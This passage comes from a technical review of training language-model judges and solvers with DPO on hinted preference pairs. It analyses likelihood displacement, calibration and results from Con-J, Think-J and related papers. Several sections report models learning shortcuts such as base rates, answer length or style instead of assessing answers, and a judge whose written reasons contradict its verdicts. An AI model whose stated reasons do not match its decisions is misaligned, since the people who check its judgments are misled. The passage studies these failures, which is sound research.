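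This matters less for judges than it seems to, because a judge's verdict depends on the total probability of all the traces that end in that verdict, and training can shift this total without reversing the order of any particular two texts. The ideal learner is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more general version of this, in which each small training step raises a text's log-probability if the text really wins more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the text wins less often.

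### The base-rate shortcut

The derivation holds even if $p$ doesn't come from understanding the problem. Suppose 80% of the answers in the training data are right and a model ignores both the question and the answer, so its $p$ is 0.8 for every input. At the optimum it favours "right" every time, which orders 80% of the pairs correctly and lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The training curves would look good even though the model had learned only the base rate.

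At $\beta = 0.1$, this model would argue "wrong" about once in a million samples. As a judge, it would accept every wrong answer, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would have the same confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

Balancing the verdicts removes this shortcut. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model that ignores its input has a $p$ of 0.5. The true odds are then 1, so the formula leaves the reference odds unchanged and the loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to use something in the question or the answer.

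The model could still be relying on something superficial. If a balanced dataset is half geometry and half algebra, and 90% of the geometry answers and 10% of the algebra answers are right, a model that recognises only the topic orders 90% of the pairs correctly. Pairing by question prevents this. If every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, as in the two rows of the coat example, $p$ is 0.5 for anything the model could learn from the question alone.

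Neither correction removes clues in the answers. If the right answers came from a strong model and the wrong ones from a weak model, a judge could learn to recognise the strong model's style. A developer can reduce this risk by taking both answers from the same model, although wrong answers may still be longer or messier than right ones.

A judge calibrated on balanced data would also be too sceptical in everyday use, where most answers may be right. Suppose half the training answers are right, and the judge estimates from certain evidence that an answer is 70% likely to be right. If 80% of answers are right in everyday use, the same evidence makes an answer about 90% likely to be right, because the prior odds are four times higher.

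### Doubt and reasons

A verdict pair cannot reward a stated confidence of 70%. Consider two traces for the same answer, one ending "The answer is right" and the other "The answer is probably right, at about 70%". If the labels depend only on the verdict, both traces are chosen when the answer is right and rejected when it is wrong. Since both are chosen equally often, DPO does not favor either, and an ideal learner would use them in the same proportion as the reference model.

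A measure that depends on the stated confidence gives the two traces different scores. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30, where lower is better. Developers who want a model to state its doubts need labels or a loss that depend on the stated confidence.

Even for an ideal learner with $\beta = 1$, uncertainty appears only as variation between samples. Each trace supports one verdict, so a reader has to sample many traces to discover that 30% support the other. Developers often remove this variation too. Ye and colleagues evaluated Con-J at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. If the traces differ only in stance, a 70% preference for "right" then produces "right" every time.

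The loss is equally indifferent to whether a trace cites the real error. The log-probability of a trace is the sum of two parts,

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{reasons} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{verdict} \mid x, \text{reasons}),$$

and training can lower the loss by changing either one. In the coat example, a model could learn to check £96 by taking 20% off. It could also learn to say "wrong" after whatever reasons it happens to write.

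The loss somewhat favors good reasons. If the verdicts are balanced and the questions paired, a model can't predict the chosen verdict without information about the answer, and valid arithmetic is an obvious source of that information. But the model may do the useful computation internally and write different reasoning, and the loss would be just as low.

Ye and colleagues argue that training on rationales makes a judge less likely to absorb biases in the labels, because the model must also learn representations that predict the rationale. They support this with a loss that adds the log-likelihood of the rationale to that of the verdict. That is an SFT loss on chosen texts, but they trained Con-J almost entirely with DPO. The argument may still hold for DPO, but the formula does not show that it does.

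Errors in reasoning can also depend on very few words. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 wrong solutions to school maths problems by Llama-3-8B. They resampled the rest of each solution 64 times from every token to find the first token after which all 64 continuations failed. In one solution it was the word "owed", where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer. When they made the model choose a different token at that point, 31% of new attempts succeeded, and 90% of the problems were solved at least once in 64 attempts.

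Plain DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected trace, including the correct steps before the mistake. Lin and colleagues instead gave more weight to tokens that were more probable under a model trained on wrong solutions than under one trained on right solutions. Average accuracy on GSM8K across three models was 77.2%, compared with 70.5% and 71.3% for two versions of plain DPO. Adding an SFT term to DPO without weighting tokens reached 75.4%, so the weighting may account for only a small part of the gain. Lin and colleagues used natural traces, produced by models solving problems. The decisive token may be harder to find in induced traces, because a model told to defend £96 can go wrong anywhere as long as it reaches the required verdict.

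### What the two traces have in common

When a model writes with a hint, its trace can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the problem, such as opening with the conclusion or referring to information that the trained model won't have. If both traces in a pair have the same pattern, its effect on the DPO loss partly cancels out.

Suppose both traces begin with the same words $a$, for instance "As stated above". After these words, the chosen trace continues with $b_w$ and the rejected one with $b_l$. The log-ratio of each trace splits into two parts:

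$$\Delta(y_w) = \Delta(a) + \Delta(b_w \mid a), \qquad \Delta(y_l) = \Delta(a) + \Delta(b_l \mid a).$$

DPO uses only the difference between the two, so $\Delta(a)$ cancels. The pair therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the opening, although training on the rest of the text may still change it.

The cancellation is exact only while the two texts are identical. If "as stated above" appears after the traces diverge, its probability depends on different preceding words in each trace, and training can change the two probabilities by different amounts. A confident tone throughout both traces will mostly cancel, so an ideal learner would keep the reference model's tone. The learner's overconfidence would come from how consistently it picks one verdict.

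Habits that appear in only one of the two traces don't cancel. Arguing for something false is often harder than arguing for something true, so a model given a false hint may write strained or evasive prose. DPO would then train the model to avoid such prose, which lowers the loss without improving the model's judgement. Balancing verdicts and pairing by question don't help, because the trace with the true hint is the chosen one in every pair. At test time the model isn't given a false hint to defend, so it can write fluently in support of the wrong verdict.

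An SFT term makes the shared opening $a$ more probable, because it raises the log-probability of the whole chosen text without subtracting that of the rejected text. Ye and colleagues make a related point about training judges with SFT alone. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can both be correct judgments for different inputs, so a model trained to reproduce such texts may mainly learn their common wording and not which answer has the errors.

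Con-J does include an SFT term, but its weight is only one millionth. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the DPO loss initially pushes up the log-probability of a chosen text with a weight of 0.05, which is 50,000 times the weight of the SFT term. Con-J's SFT term should therefore reinforce shared artefacts very little. Training by SFT alone has no such protection against them, which may partly explain why most evidence of harm from induced traces comes from SFT.

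### Falling probability of the chosen texts

As the earlier example showed, DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen text less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls more. Several groups reported in 2024 that both probabilities tend to fall in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and studied which text becomes more probable instead.

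They began with the simplest case, training models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of this drop was harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced "Yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

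The explanation is partly geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token. Other tokens whose vectors lie in that direction then gain more than the chosen one.

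For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each text and comparing the totals. The pairs that score highest on this measure contribute most to displacement. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses, and displacement lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Verdict pairs could be especially prone to this. The two hinted prompts are nearly identical, and both traces discuss the same question and answer, often with the same calculations. This similarity helps shared artefacts cancel, but chosen texts also tend to lose probability when the two texts in a pair are similar. Razin and colleagues found that measures based on shared tokens did not identify the harmful pairs, so similar wording alone does not show that verdict pairs are harmful. A developer would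 need to compute Razin and colleagues' score on the actual traces.

The ideal-learner formula allows displacement because it fixes the odds between $R$ and $W$ but not their combined probability. A model could satisfy it while almost always writing something else, such as a judgment with no readable verdict. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely. In a judge, that response could be a stock phrase or its habitual verdict. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that low-probability outputs lose a disproportionate share of their probability. Induced traces may well have low probability, since the model wrote them from a hinted prompt and training scores them under the ordinary one.

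The decline also affects texts outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected texts dropped sharply on a test set. In experiments that marked shorter reasoning traces as chosen, *ChainPrune* (2026) linked the tendency of the two probabilities to move together to a drop in reasoning performance.

Pipano and colleagues tracked individual texts through four passes over a dataset of forum-post summaries. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later one. They attribute this to the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference. The DPO loss also fits a version of the problem in which the penalty covers only the texts in the dataset. In that version, if some text outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward, every text in the dataset ends with at most 37% of its original probability.

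### Remedies and their costs for induced pairs

Pipano and colleagues' loss, SquaredPO, replaces the fixed $\beta$ with one that grows as a text's probability falls, which pulls that probability back towards the reference model's. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling under SquaredPO. After four passes, GPT-4 chose the SquaredPO model's summaries over the original model's 51% of the time, compared with 35% for DPO. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead.

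A more common remedy is to add an SFT term. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that this largely prevents the decline in the probability of chosen texts, though its model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target. Razin and colleagues got better results in their refusal experiment by removing the pairs whose two texts were most similar.

These remedies do not reliably make a model more accurate. Li compared 20 versions of DPO, including several designed to protect chosen texts, by training a small Qwen model on GSM8K five times with each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The best, ORPO, which builds SFT into the loss, scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO. Lin and colleagues found a gain of about the same size from adding an SFT term, so a modest benefit is plausible.

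For induced pairs, both usual remedies have an extra drawback. A strong SFT term keeps the chosen traces probable but also teaches the model any habits that the hint left in them. Filtering out pairs with similar traces avoids this, but it probably removes many of the pairs in which those habits would have cancelled. SquaredPO needs neither an SFT term nor a filter, but its $\beta$ varies from text to text, so a shared opening no longer cancels exactly once the two traces' probabilities change by different amounts.

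## What judges and solvers gain from constructed pairs

Con-J is the fullest test so far of DPO on pairs written under opposite verdict hints, although its training data also include natural pairs. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but it is hard to establish why, because the comparison meant to show the value of the hints also changed the amount of training data.

### Con-J and its variants

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on private collections of human preferences. These contained about 120,000 comparisons of creative writing such as poems and headlines, 50,000 of school maths, and 50,000 of code. One person labelled each comparison and another checked the label. Accuracy is the percentage of unseen comparisons in which the judge picks the answer people preferred, so guessing gives 50%.

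| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Con-J without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without DPO (SFT on chosen texts) | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J without reasons | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
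| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

The scalar reward model, trained on the same human labels, scores each answer without writing any text. It performed nearly as well as Con-J, whose lead was statistically significant only in creative writing. Most of Con-J's improvement over the untrained model therefore seems to come from the labels.

A version trained on public data improved unevenly. On RewardBench, a public test for judges, accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 44.8% to 79.6%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.4%.

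SFT on the chosen judgments alone added less than two points in each area. This fits the argument that a judge learns little from texts whose wording is much the same whichever answer wins. But the size of the gap may be misleading, because the SFT variant may have trained at a learning rate too low to change it much. Ye and colleagues give a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Con-J and no separate rate for the SFT variant. *J4R* also used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its DPO judge, but used a rate twenty times higher for its SFT judge.

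Removing the small SFT term from the full method lowered performance in maths by 3.7 points and had almost no effect elsewhere. Without the term, the chosen texts also lost the most probability in maths. Their average log-ratio, multiplied by the DPO constant, was −2.37 in maths, compared with −0.73 in creative writing and −0.46 in code. This pattern matches the likelihood displacement described earlier. The size of the effect is still surprising for a term with a weight of one millionth, and Ye and colleagues do not report repeated training runs that would rule out chance.

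### Hints or simply more data

Without the hinted pairs, accuracy fell by 11.1 points in creative writing, 7.6 in maths and 1.9 in code, though the drop in code was not significant. These figures don't isolate the effect of the hints, because the variant without hints also had fewer pairs and covered fewer comparisons. It lost every comparison on which the model's eight samples agreed.

The difference was probably large for maths. If each of the 50,000 comparisons contributed its hinted pair, only about 14,000 of the judge's 64,000 pairs were natural, and they came from at most 14,000 comparisons.

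A smaller experiment in the same paper allows an estimate of how much accuracy would drop with that much less data. Two maths judges, each trained on 3,181 pairs, scored 67.6% and 64.3%, while training on the full set of 64,000 gave 85.0%. If accuracy rises by equal amounts each time the data double, 14,000 pairs should give about 75%, and the variant without hints scored 77.4%. The estimate is crude because the small sets had passed an extra filter, but the number of pairs alone could account for the whole loss in maths.

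Ye and colleagues attribute the result to coverage, because hints ensure that every comparison can contribute a pair. This is a practical benefit, but the result does not show that a hinted trace teaches more than a natural trace for the same comparison. Testing that would require two training sets, one hinted and one natural, with the same comparisons and the same number of pairs.

The variant without reasons makes coverage look even more important. It outputs only the number of the better answer, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from Con-J's in any area. A developer can build a training pair for this variant from any comparison, without a hint, by writing down the right number and the wrong one. Ye and colleagues suggest that reasons did not help because the answers already contained step-by-step working. This is plausible for maths but less so for creative writing, where reasons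 also made no difference even though a headline contains no working.

### Two other judges

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a second comparison between induced and sampled traces. It first fine-tunes a judge on 707 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and uses the same examples to train a critic, which receives a verdict and writes reasoning for it. The judge then assesses a new comparison without help, and the critic writes a trace for the opposite verdict. The critic's trace becomes the rejected text if the judge was right and the chosen text if the judge was wrong. Each pair therefore contains one sampled trace from the judge and one induced trace from the critic.

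The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the 707 examples only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| SFT on correct traces | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO and SFT, with sampled pairs | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| DPO and SFT, with the critic's traces | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| DPO alone, with the critic's traces | 81.2 | 82.5 |
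| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The critic's traces added 2.0 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen over pairs made by repeated sampling. As with Con-J, sampling probably supplied pairs for fewer comparisons, so better coverage could explain some or all of the gain. SFT on correct traces did not improve the starting judge, even though Huang and colleagues built those traces with the same critic. This supports Con-J's finding that the rejected texts matter.

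GRPO scored highest. In this form of reinforcement learning, the judge writes several natural traces for each comparison and is rewarded for right verdicts, without a critic or induced traces. It beat training on the critic's pairs by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, so induced pairs are useful here mainly because they take less compute and work from a fixed dataset.

When a pair mixes natural and induced traces, the model may also learn to tell them apart by style instead of assessing the answers, a risk that Con-J's hinted pairs avoid. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the training comparisons, so that in those pairs its own trace is chosen and the critic's is rejected. A model that learned only to distinguish the judge's style from the critic's would order 80% of the pairs correctly. The measured gains show that the models learned more than this, but not how much of the training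 signal taught them only to recognise the critic.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of hinted pairs alone by comparing RAG-Match, the search-rating model, before and after its preference stage on 1,728 query–document pairs. The share of document pairs it put in the right order rose from 80.9% to 83.3%. NDCG@1, which measures the quality of the top result on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.882 to 0.902.

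The ratings themselves changed more. Exactly correct ratings rose from 42.9% of cases to 52.2%. Ratings that were too high fell from 50.2% to 33.6%, while ratings that were too low rose from 6.8% to 14.2%. Jiang and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measured errors in the ratings, not the model's confidence in them.

The preference stage simultaneously introduced hinted traces, 3,000 human ratings, and an extra loss term that trains the model directly on the correct rating. The model had previously learned from GPT-5.2's ratings, which were right only 76.6% of the time in a manual check, so the human ratings could have improved it even without paired traces.

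Training on the human-rated data could also have lowered the model's ratings because that data had lower ratings on average. On the scale from 0 to 3, the average rating was 1.75 in the earlier training data, 1.55 in the human-rated data and 1.29 in the test set. A model that merely learned to give lower ratings would have moved toward the test set's average. Jiang and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is training on the 3,000 human ratings without any traces.

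### Verdicts that improve faster than their reasons

Con-J's verdicts were equally accurate without reasons, so the reasons must be useful for something else, such as letting a person check the judge. Ye and colleagues therefore examined how the reasons changed with more training. In the first version of the paper, they used GPT-4o to rate the reasons given by five maths judges, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs. Each set of reasons was scored from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency, meaning whether the reasons favoured the same answer as the verdict. Correctness rose with more training, but consistency fell. The conference version extends the series to 64,000 pairs, with the same results.

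One of Con-J's inconsistent judgments was on a problem about soldiers who have five days to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for the first three days, so they must average 475 metres a day over the last two. The first answer subtracted wrongly and gave 700, and Con-J correctly preferred the second. However, its reasons did not explain this choice, since they described the first answer as "straightforward and accurate" and said that the second was also correct.

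Human raters found a similar pattern. Six graduate students assessed judgments on 100 maths comparisons, with three raters for each. Con-J scored clearly higher than the untrained model on correctness, averaging 3.47 against 2.95, but slightly lower on consistency, averaging 2.87 against 2.91 on a three-point scale. Ye and colleagues noticed that whenever GPT-4o and the raters disagreed about consistency, GPT-4o had given the higher score, so its ratings may miss some contradictions.

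Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels improve the verdict more than the reasoning because the labels concern only the verdict. The DPO loss allows the verdict to improve without the reasoning, since it does not require the verdict to follow from the written reasons. The verdict is also easier to learn because it is a single number, while better reasons require different words for every problem.

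The inconsistent cases only partly fit this account. If the verdict had simply overtaken the reasons, many of these cases should combine an accurate verdict with poor reasons. But Con-J was right in 59.9% of the cases that GPT-4o rated as inconsistent or unclear, compared with 85.0% overall. Raters who discussed such cases found that the reasons often didn't clearly favor either answer, because they praised "the answer" without identifying which one or listed faults in both. Many of these cases seem to involve difficult questions on which both the reasons and the verdict were weak. Ye and colleagues suggest having a person check the verdict when it is inconsistent with the reasons.

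The untrained model judged more accurately when given Con-J's reasons, and reasons from better-trained judges helped more. This is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, because reasons usually reveal which answer the judge prefers, and the untrained model could have adopted that preference without following the argument. A test that removed the preference from the reasons would be more informative.

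Training could also reward good reasons directly. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that scores sampled judgments on whether their reasons are sound, cover what matters and support the decision. Even when every sample reaches the right verdict, the method forms preference pairs by ranking the reasons. These pairs use natural traces and contain information that a verdict label cannot provide.

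The small experiment with 3,181 pairs per judge gives some support for this approach. One judge trained on pairs whose chosen reasons had received full marks from GPT-4o, and the other on pairs whose chosen reasons had not. The first was 3.3 points more accurate, and its own reasons scored slightly higher for correctness (4.25 against 4.15), but it was no more consistent. GPT-4o may have given full marks more often on easy problems, in which case the two judges differed in the questions they trained on as well as in the quality of the reasons.

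### Training with injected biases

The clearest benefit of training with reasons appeared when Ye and colleagues corrupted the data. They took maths comparisons in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, and added a misleading clue to a chosen share of the training set. To create format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer in everyday language and the other in formal mathematical language. To create verbosity bias, they had it add a summary to the end of the preferred answer. A judge could then pick the right answer by its style or length and ignore the maths.

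One test set reversed the clue, so relying on it led to the wrong answer. On this set, Con-J trained with reasons did significantly better than Con-J trained without them when the format clue affected more than 20% of the training data, or when the verbosity clue affected more than 33%. On the unmodified test set, the two versions were about equally accurate on average.

That average hides a large difference, which shows up when the clue was present throughout the training data:

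| Verbosity bias in all training data | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J with reasons | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Con-J without reasons | 83.0% | 47.1% |

Accuracy depended heavily on length after training without reasons, with a gap of 36 points between the two groups. Training with reasons narrowed the gap to 9 points, but it also lowered accuracy wherever relying on length gave the right answer.

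Ye and colleagues attribute the protection to the judge having to predict the reasons as well as the verdict. Another possibility is that writing reasons lets the judge use more of what it already knew about maths. They found some evidence of this by comparing Con-J with the scalar model at a moderate level of format bias. The untrained model was right in 85.6% of the cases that only Con-J judged correctly, compared with 49.8% of those that only the scalar model judged correctly. But prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Con-J still beat the untrained model on ordinary test questions when up to two-thirds of the training data contained the format clue.

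Both versions of Con-J were trained with DPO and differed only in whether they wrote reasons. The experiment therefore supports training on reasons and verdicts together. It does not compare induced reasons with natural ones, and the two kinds might protect equally well.

### Solvers and the quality of reasoning

A solver answers questions instead of judging answers. Pairs for a solver normally match a trace that reaches the right final answer with one that reaches a wrong answer. In April 2026, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in *Decomposing the Delta*. They sampled natural traces for 3,500 maths problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, and used DPO to train its larger relative Nemotron-8B on all four combinations of right and wrong answers.

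Every combination, even preferring wrong answers to right ones, raised the average maths score above the base model's 71.1%. The usual arrangement, preferring a right answer to a wrong one, scored highest at 73.0%. Preferring one wrong answer to another scored lowest at 71.9%. On science and other technical questions, the four results ranged from 56.6% to 57.3%, with slightly higher scores when the rejected answer was wrong.

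Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what a solver learns comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the correctness of the final answer. A trace can reach a wrong answer through one slip after many good steps, and another can reach the right answer despite a gap in its logic. To measure quality, they had a separate model rate traces from 1 to 5 on five points:

- whether the trace uses the facts of the problem correctly
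- whether the overall plan makes sense
- whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence)
- whether the calculations are accurate
- whether the trace avoids padding and digressions

They then took all the rejected traces from one weak 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen traces from increasingly strong models. The average gap in step coherence grew from about 1 point to about 2. Maths scores hardly changed, but scores on technical questions and coding improved as the gap widened. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable of the five measures for choosing pairs.

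These experiments make the explanation plausible but don't rule out others. Stronger models also write in different styles and get more answers right. The measures also overlap. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for plan quality. Lee and colleagues compared their selected pairs with the full set but not with 5,000 random pairs, which might have done equally well.

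The gain from reversed pairs is especially hard to explain by the quality of the reasoning. Traces with wrong answers probably contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer them should have done harm. The gain is also surprising because swapping the chosen and rejected texts exactly reverses the DPO update at the start of training. If the normal and reversed runs used the same traces, a small first step that helped in one should have hurt in the other.

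Part of the shared gain may therefore be unrelated to the choice of text. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from shortly before the loss settled. If they used the test scores to pick it, this alone could lift all four runs above the base model. Random variation between runs could also explain much of the 1.1-point spread. The experiment shows that correct final answers were not essential for a small gain on a model already good at maths, but it provides weaker evidence about what caused that gain.

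Correct labels should matter more for judges than for solvers. Even when a solver's final answer is wrong, most of the steps leading to it may be worth learning. A judge's accuracy is measured on its verdicts, so training it on consistently reversed labels would teach it to pick the worse answer.

Verdict hints may nevertheless create the difference in quality that Lee and colleagues consider important, because a model usually needs at least one bad step to defend a false verdict but not to defend a true one. If so, training on such pairs might improve a model's own problem-solving as well as its judging. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested this, since they measured their models only as judges.

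## Whether the training produces calibrated confidence

The gains reported for Con-J, Think-J and RAG-Match are in accuracy. A judge can become more accurate without its confidence becoming a better guide to which verdicts are correct, so calibration must be tested separately. Most of the relevant experiments use pairs that differ from Con-J's in some important way.

### Two hypotheses and their predictions

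Paired traces might teach a model to recognise errors, or they might teach it only a stance. Error recognition is plausible because the model has to favour the true verdict on thousands of different answers. To do so, it may learn signs that an answer is wrong, such as a step that doesn't follow, and use them again when it states its confidence.

If the model learns to recognise errors, its AUROC should rise, even on tasks it did not train on. If it learns a stance instead, it should become more or less confident on right and wrong answers alike, since a model can learn to sound doubtful about everything as easily as to sound sure.

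Some verifiers only accept or reject an answer, without giving a confidence level. Suppose one rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If it only becomes more lenient, both figures fall, perhaps to 36% and 7%. If it gets better at recognising errors, it can reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A fall in the share of right answers rejected is therefore little evidence of improvement unless the share of wrong answers rejected is also known.

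Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor test of the two hypotheses. A small $\beta$ can worsen it even in a model that recognises errors, and it can improve just because the model answers more questions correctly. A model that states 95% confidence every time has an ECE of 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.15 at 80% accuracy, though in both cases its confidence does nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

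### DPO with wrong labels as the rejected texts

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using the same 35,000 examples each time. The examples came from seven benchmarks covering reading comprehension, news classification, common sense, school maths and trivia.

Confidence was calculated from token probabilities, not from a number the model stated. On tasks with fixed labels, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. On maths and trivia, the model answers first and is then asked whether its answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

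| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning make confidence less reliable. However, both methods lowered the average ECE, which weakens that conclusion. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy. For DPO, this explanation fits five of the benchmarks, where accuracy rose by about as much as the ECE fell, but not the two trivia benchmarks. Accuracy dropped slightly on both, yet the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 on one and from 0.158 to 0.123 on the other, so the confidence itself must have moved closer to the actual accuracy.

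Almost all of the drop in AUROC after DPO comes from the maths benchmark GSM8K, where the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones and AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six benchmarks was 0.81 both before and after training. On GSM8K after DPO, the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence were right 82% of the time. Accuracy in the other nine tenths stayed between 93% and 98%, with little relation to confidence.

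This result has limited implications for paired traces because none of the rejected texts was an induced trace. For tasks with fixed labels, and for the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, the rejected text was a wrong label. For maths and trivia questions, it was an empty string. The yes-or-no results are still relevant, because a pair of "Yes" and "No" for the same answer resembles a verdict pair with the reasons removed. But a model can learn to prefer a worked solution to an empty string without learning anything about errors.

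After DPO, confidence was also extreme. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the SFT and DPO models were each right 58% of the time on the tenth of answers they were least confident in. The SFT model's average confidence in these answers was 0.61, and the DPO model's was 0.97. Xie and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, at which the ideal learner would argue in 98% of samples for a verdict that is 55% likely to be true. However, the model was nearly as extreme before this training, so DPO may have preserved its extreme confidence more than created it. Xie and colleagues think the earlier extremity probably came from the reinforcement learning at the end of the model's original training.

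A confidence threshold gives little control over a model whose confidence is usually very high or very low. In a further test, each model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few of its answers had a confidence between those values. The same change increased the SFT model's lookups from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious to make it.

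SFT did well here under favourable conditions. The model was trained on correct labels, including labels for whether its own sampled answers were right, and not on traces written with the answer in view. The test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, so the result shows that SFT on outcomes can calibrate a model on familiar tasks, but not whether it can do so on new ones.

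### A more lenient verifier

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used DPO on full reasoning traces. They sampled solutions to 2,000 GSM8K problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had the same model check the answers and end each check with "PASS" or "FAIL". One training set paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the other paired checks that reached the right verdict with checks that reached the wrong one. They do not describe telling the model whether the answers were right, so the traces appear to be mainly natural.

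Each trained model then solved new GSM8K problems and checked its own answers.

| Training | Problems solved | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on checks | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Nikazad and Ramanujan describe the last row as better calibrated verification, because the model rejected far fewer right answers. But it also missed more than half of its errors, up from about a third before training. Both changes would be expected if the model had simply become more lenient.

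Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate leniency from recognition. It assumes that the verifier has a degree of suspicion about every answer and rejects those above a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide and further up the scale, for wrong ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures recognition and is called $d'$:

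$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of right answers rejected}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the untrained model, this gives $0.46 - (-1.11) = 1.57$. After DPO on checks, it gives $-0.09 - (-1.72) = 1.62$. The distance between right and wrong answers therefore hardly changed, while the threshold moved by about 0.6 standard deviations towards accepting everything. This is close to what the stance hypothesis predicts.

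Nikazad and Ramanujan's test was small. The untrained model got 59 of 350 problems wrong, and the model trained on checks got 41 of 250 wrong. With so few errors, the true change in $d'$ could be about 0.6 in either direction. The shift in the threshold is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

The change helps some users and harms others. The share of rejected answers that were wrong rose from about half before training to about two thirds afterwards, so a rejection became more informative. But the share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 7% to 10%, so a developer who relies on the model to catch errors would be worse off.

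The training loss fell nearly to zero even though the model saw each pair only once, so the model must have found some general way to tell chosen texts from rejected ones. Yet on new problems it was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The base-rate shortcut would explain both results if most of the answers in the training data were right. Nikazad and Ramanujan also gave extra weight to pairs with real wrong texts, which implies that other pairs had synthetic ones. The model may have recognised the synthetic texts by their style.

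### Rewriting only the confidence

CURE, a method from *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), provides better evidence that preference pairs can teach error recognition. It uses the pairs to change how confident the model is in its factual claims without changing the claims themselves.

1. The model responds to a factual question with a series of claims. For each claim, it explains in a sentence or two how sure it is and gives a number between 0 and 1.
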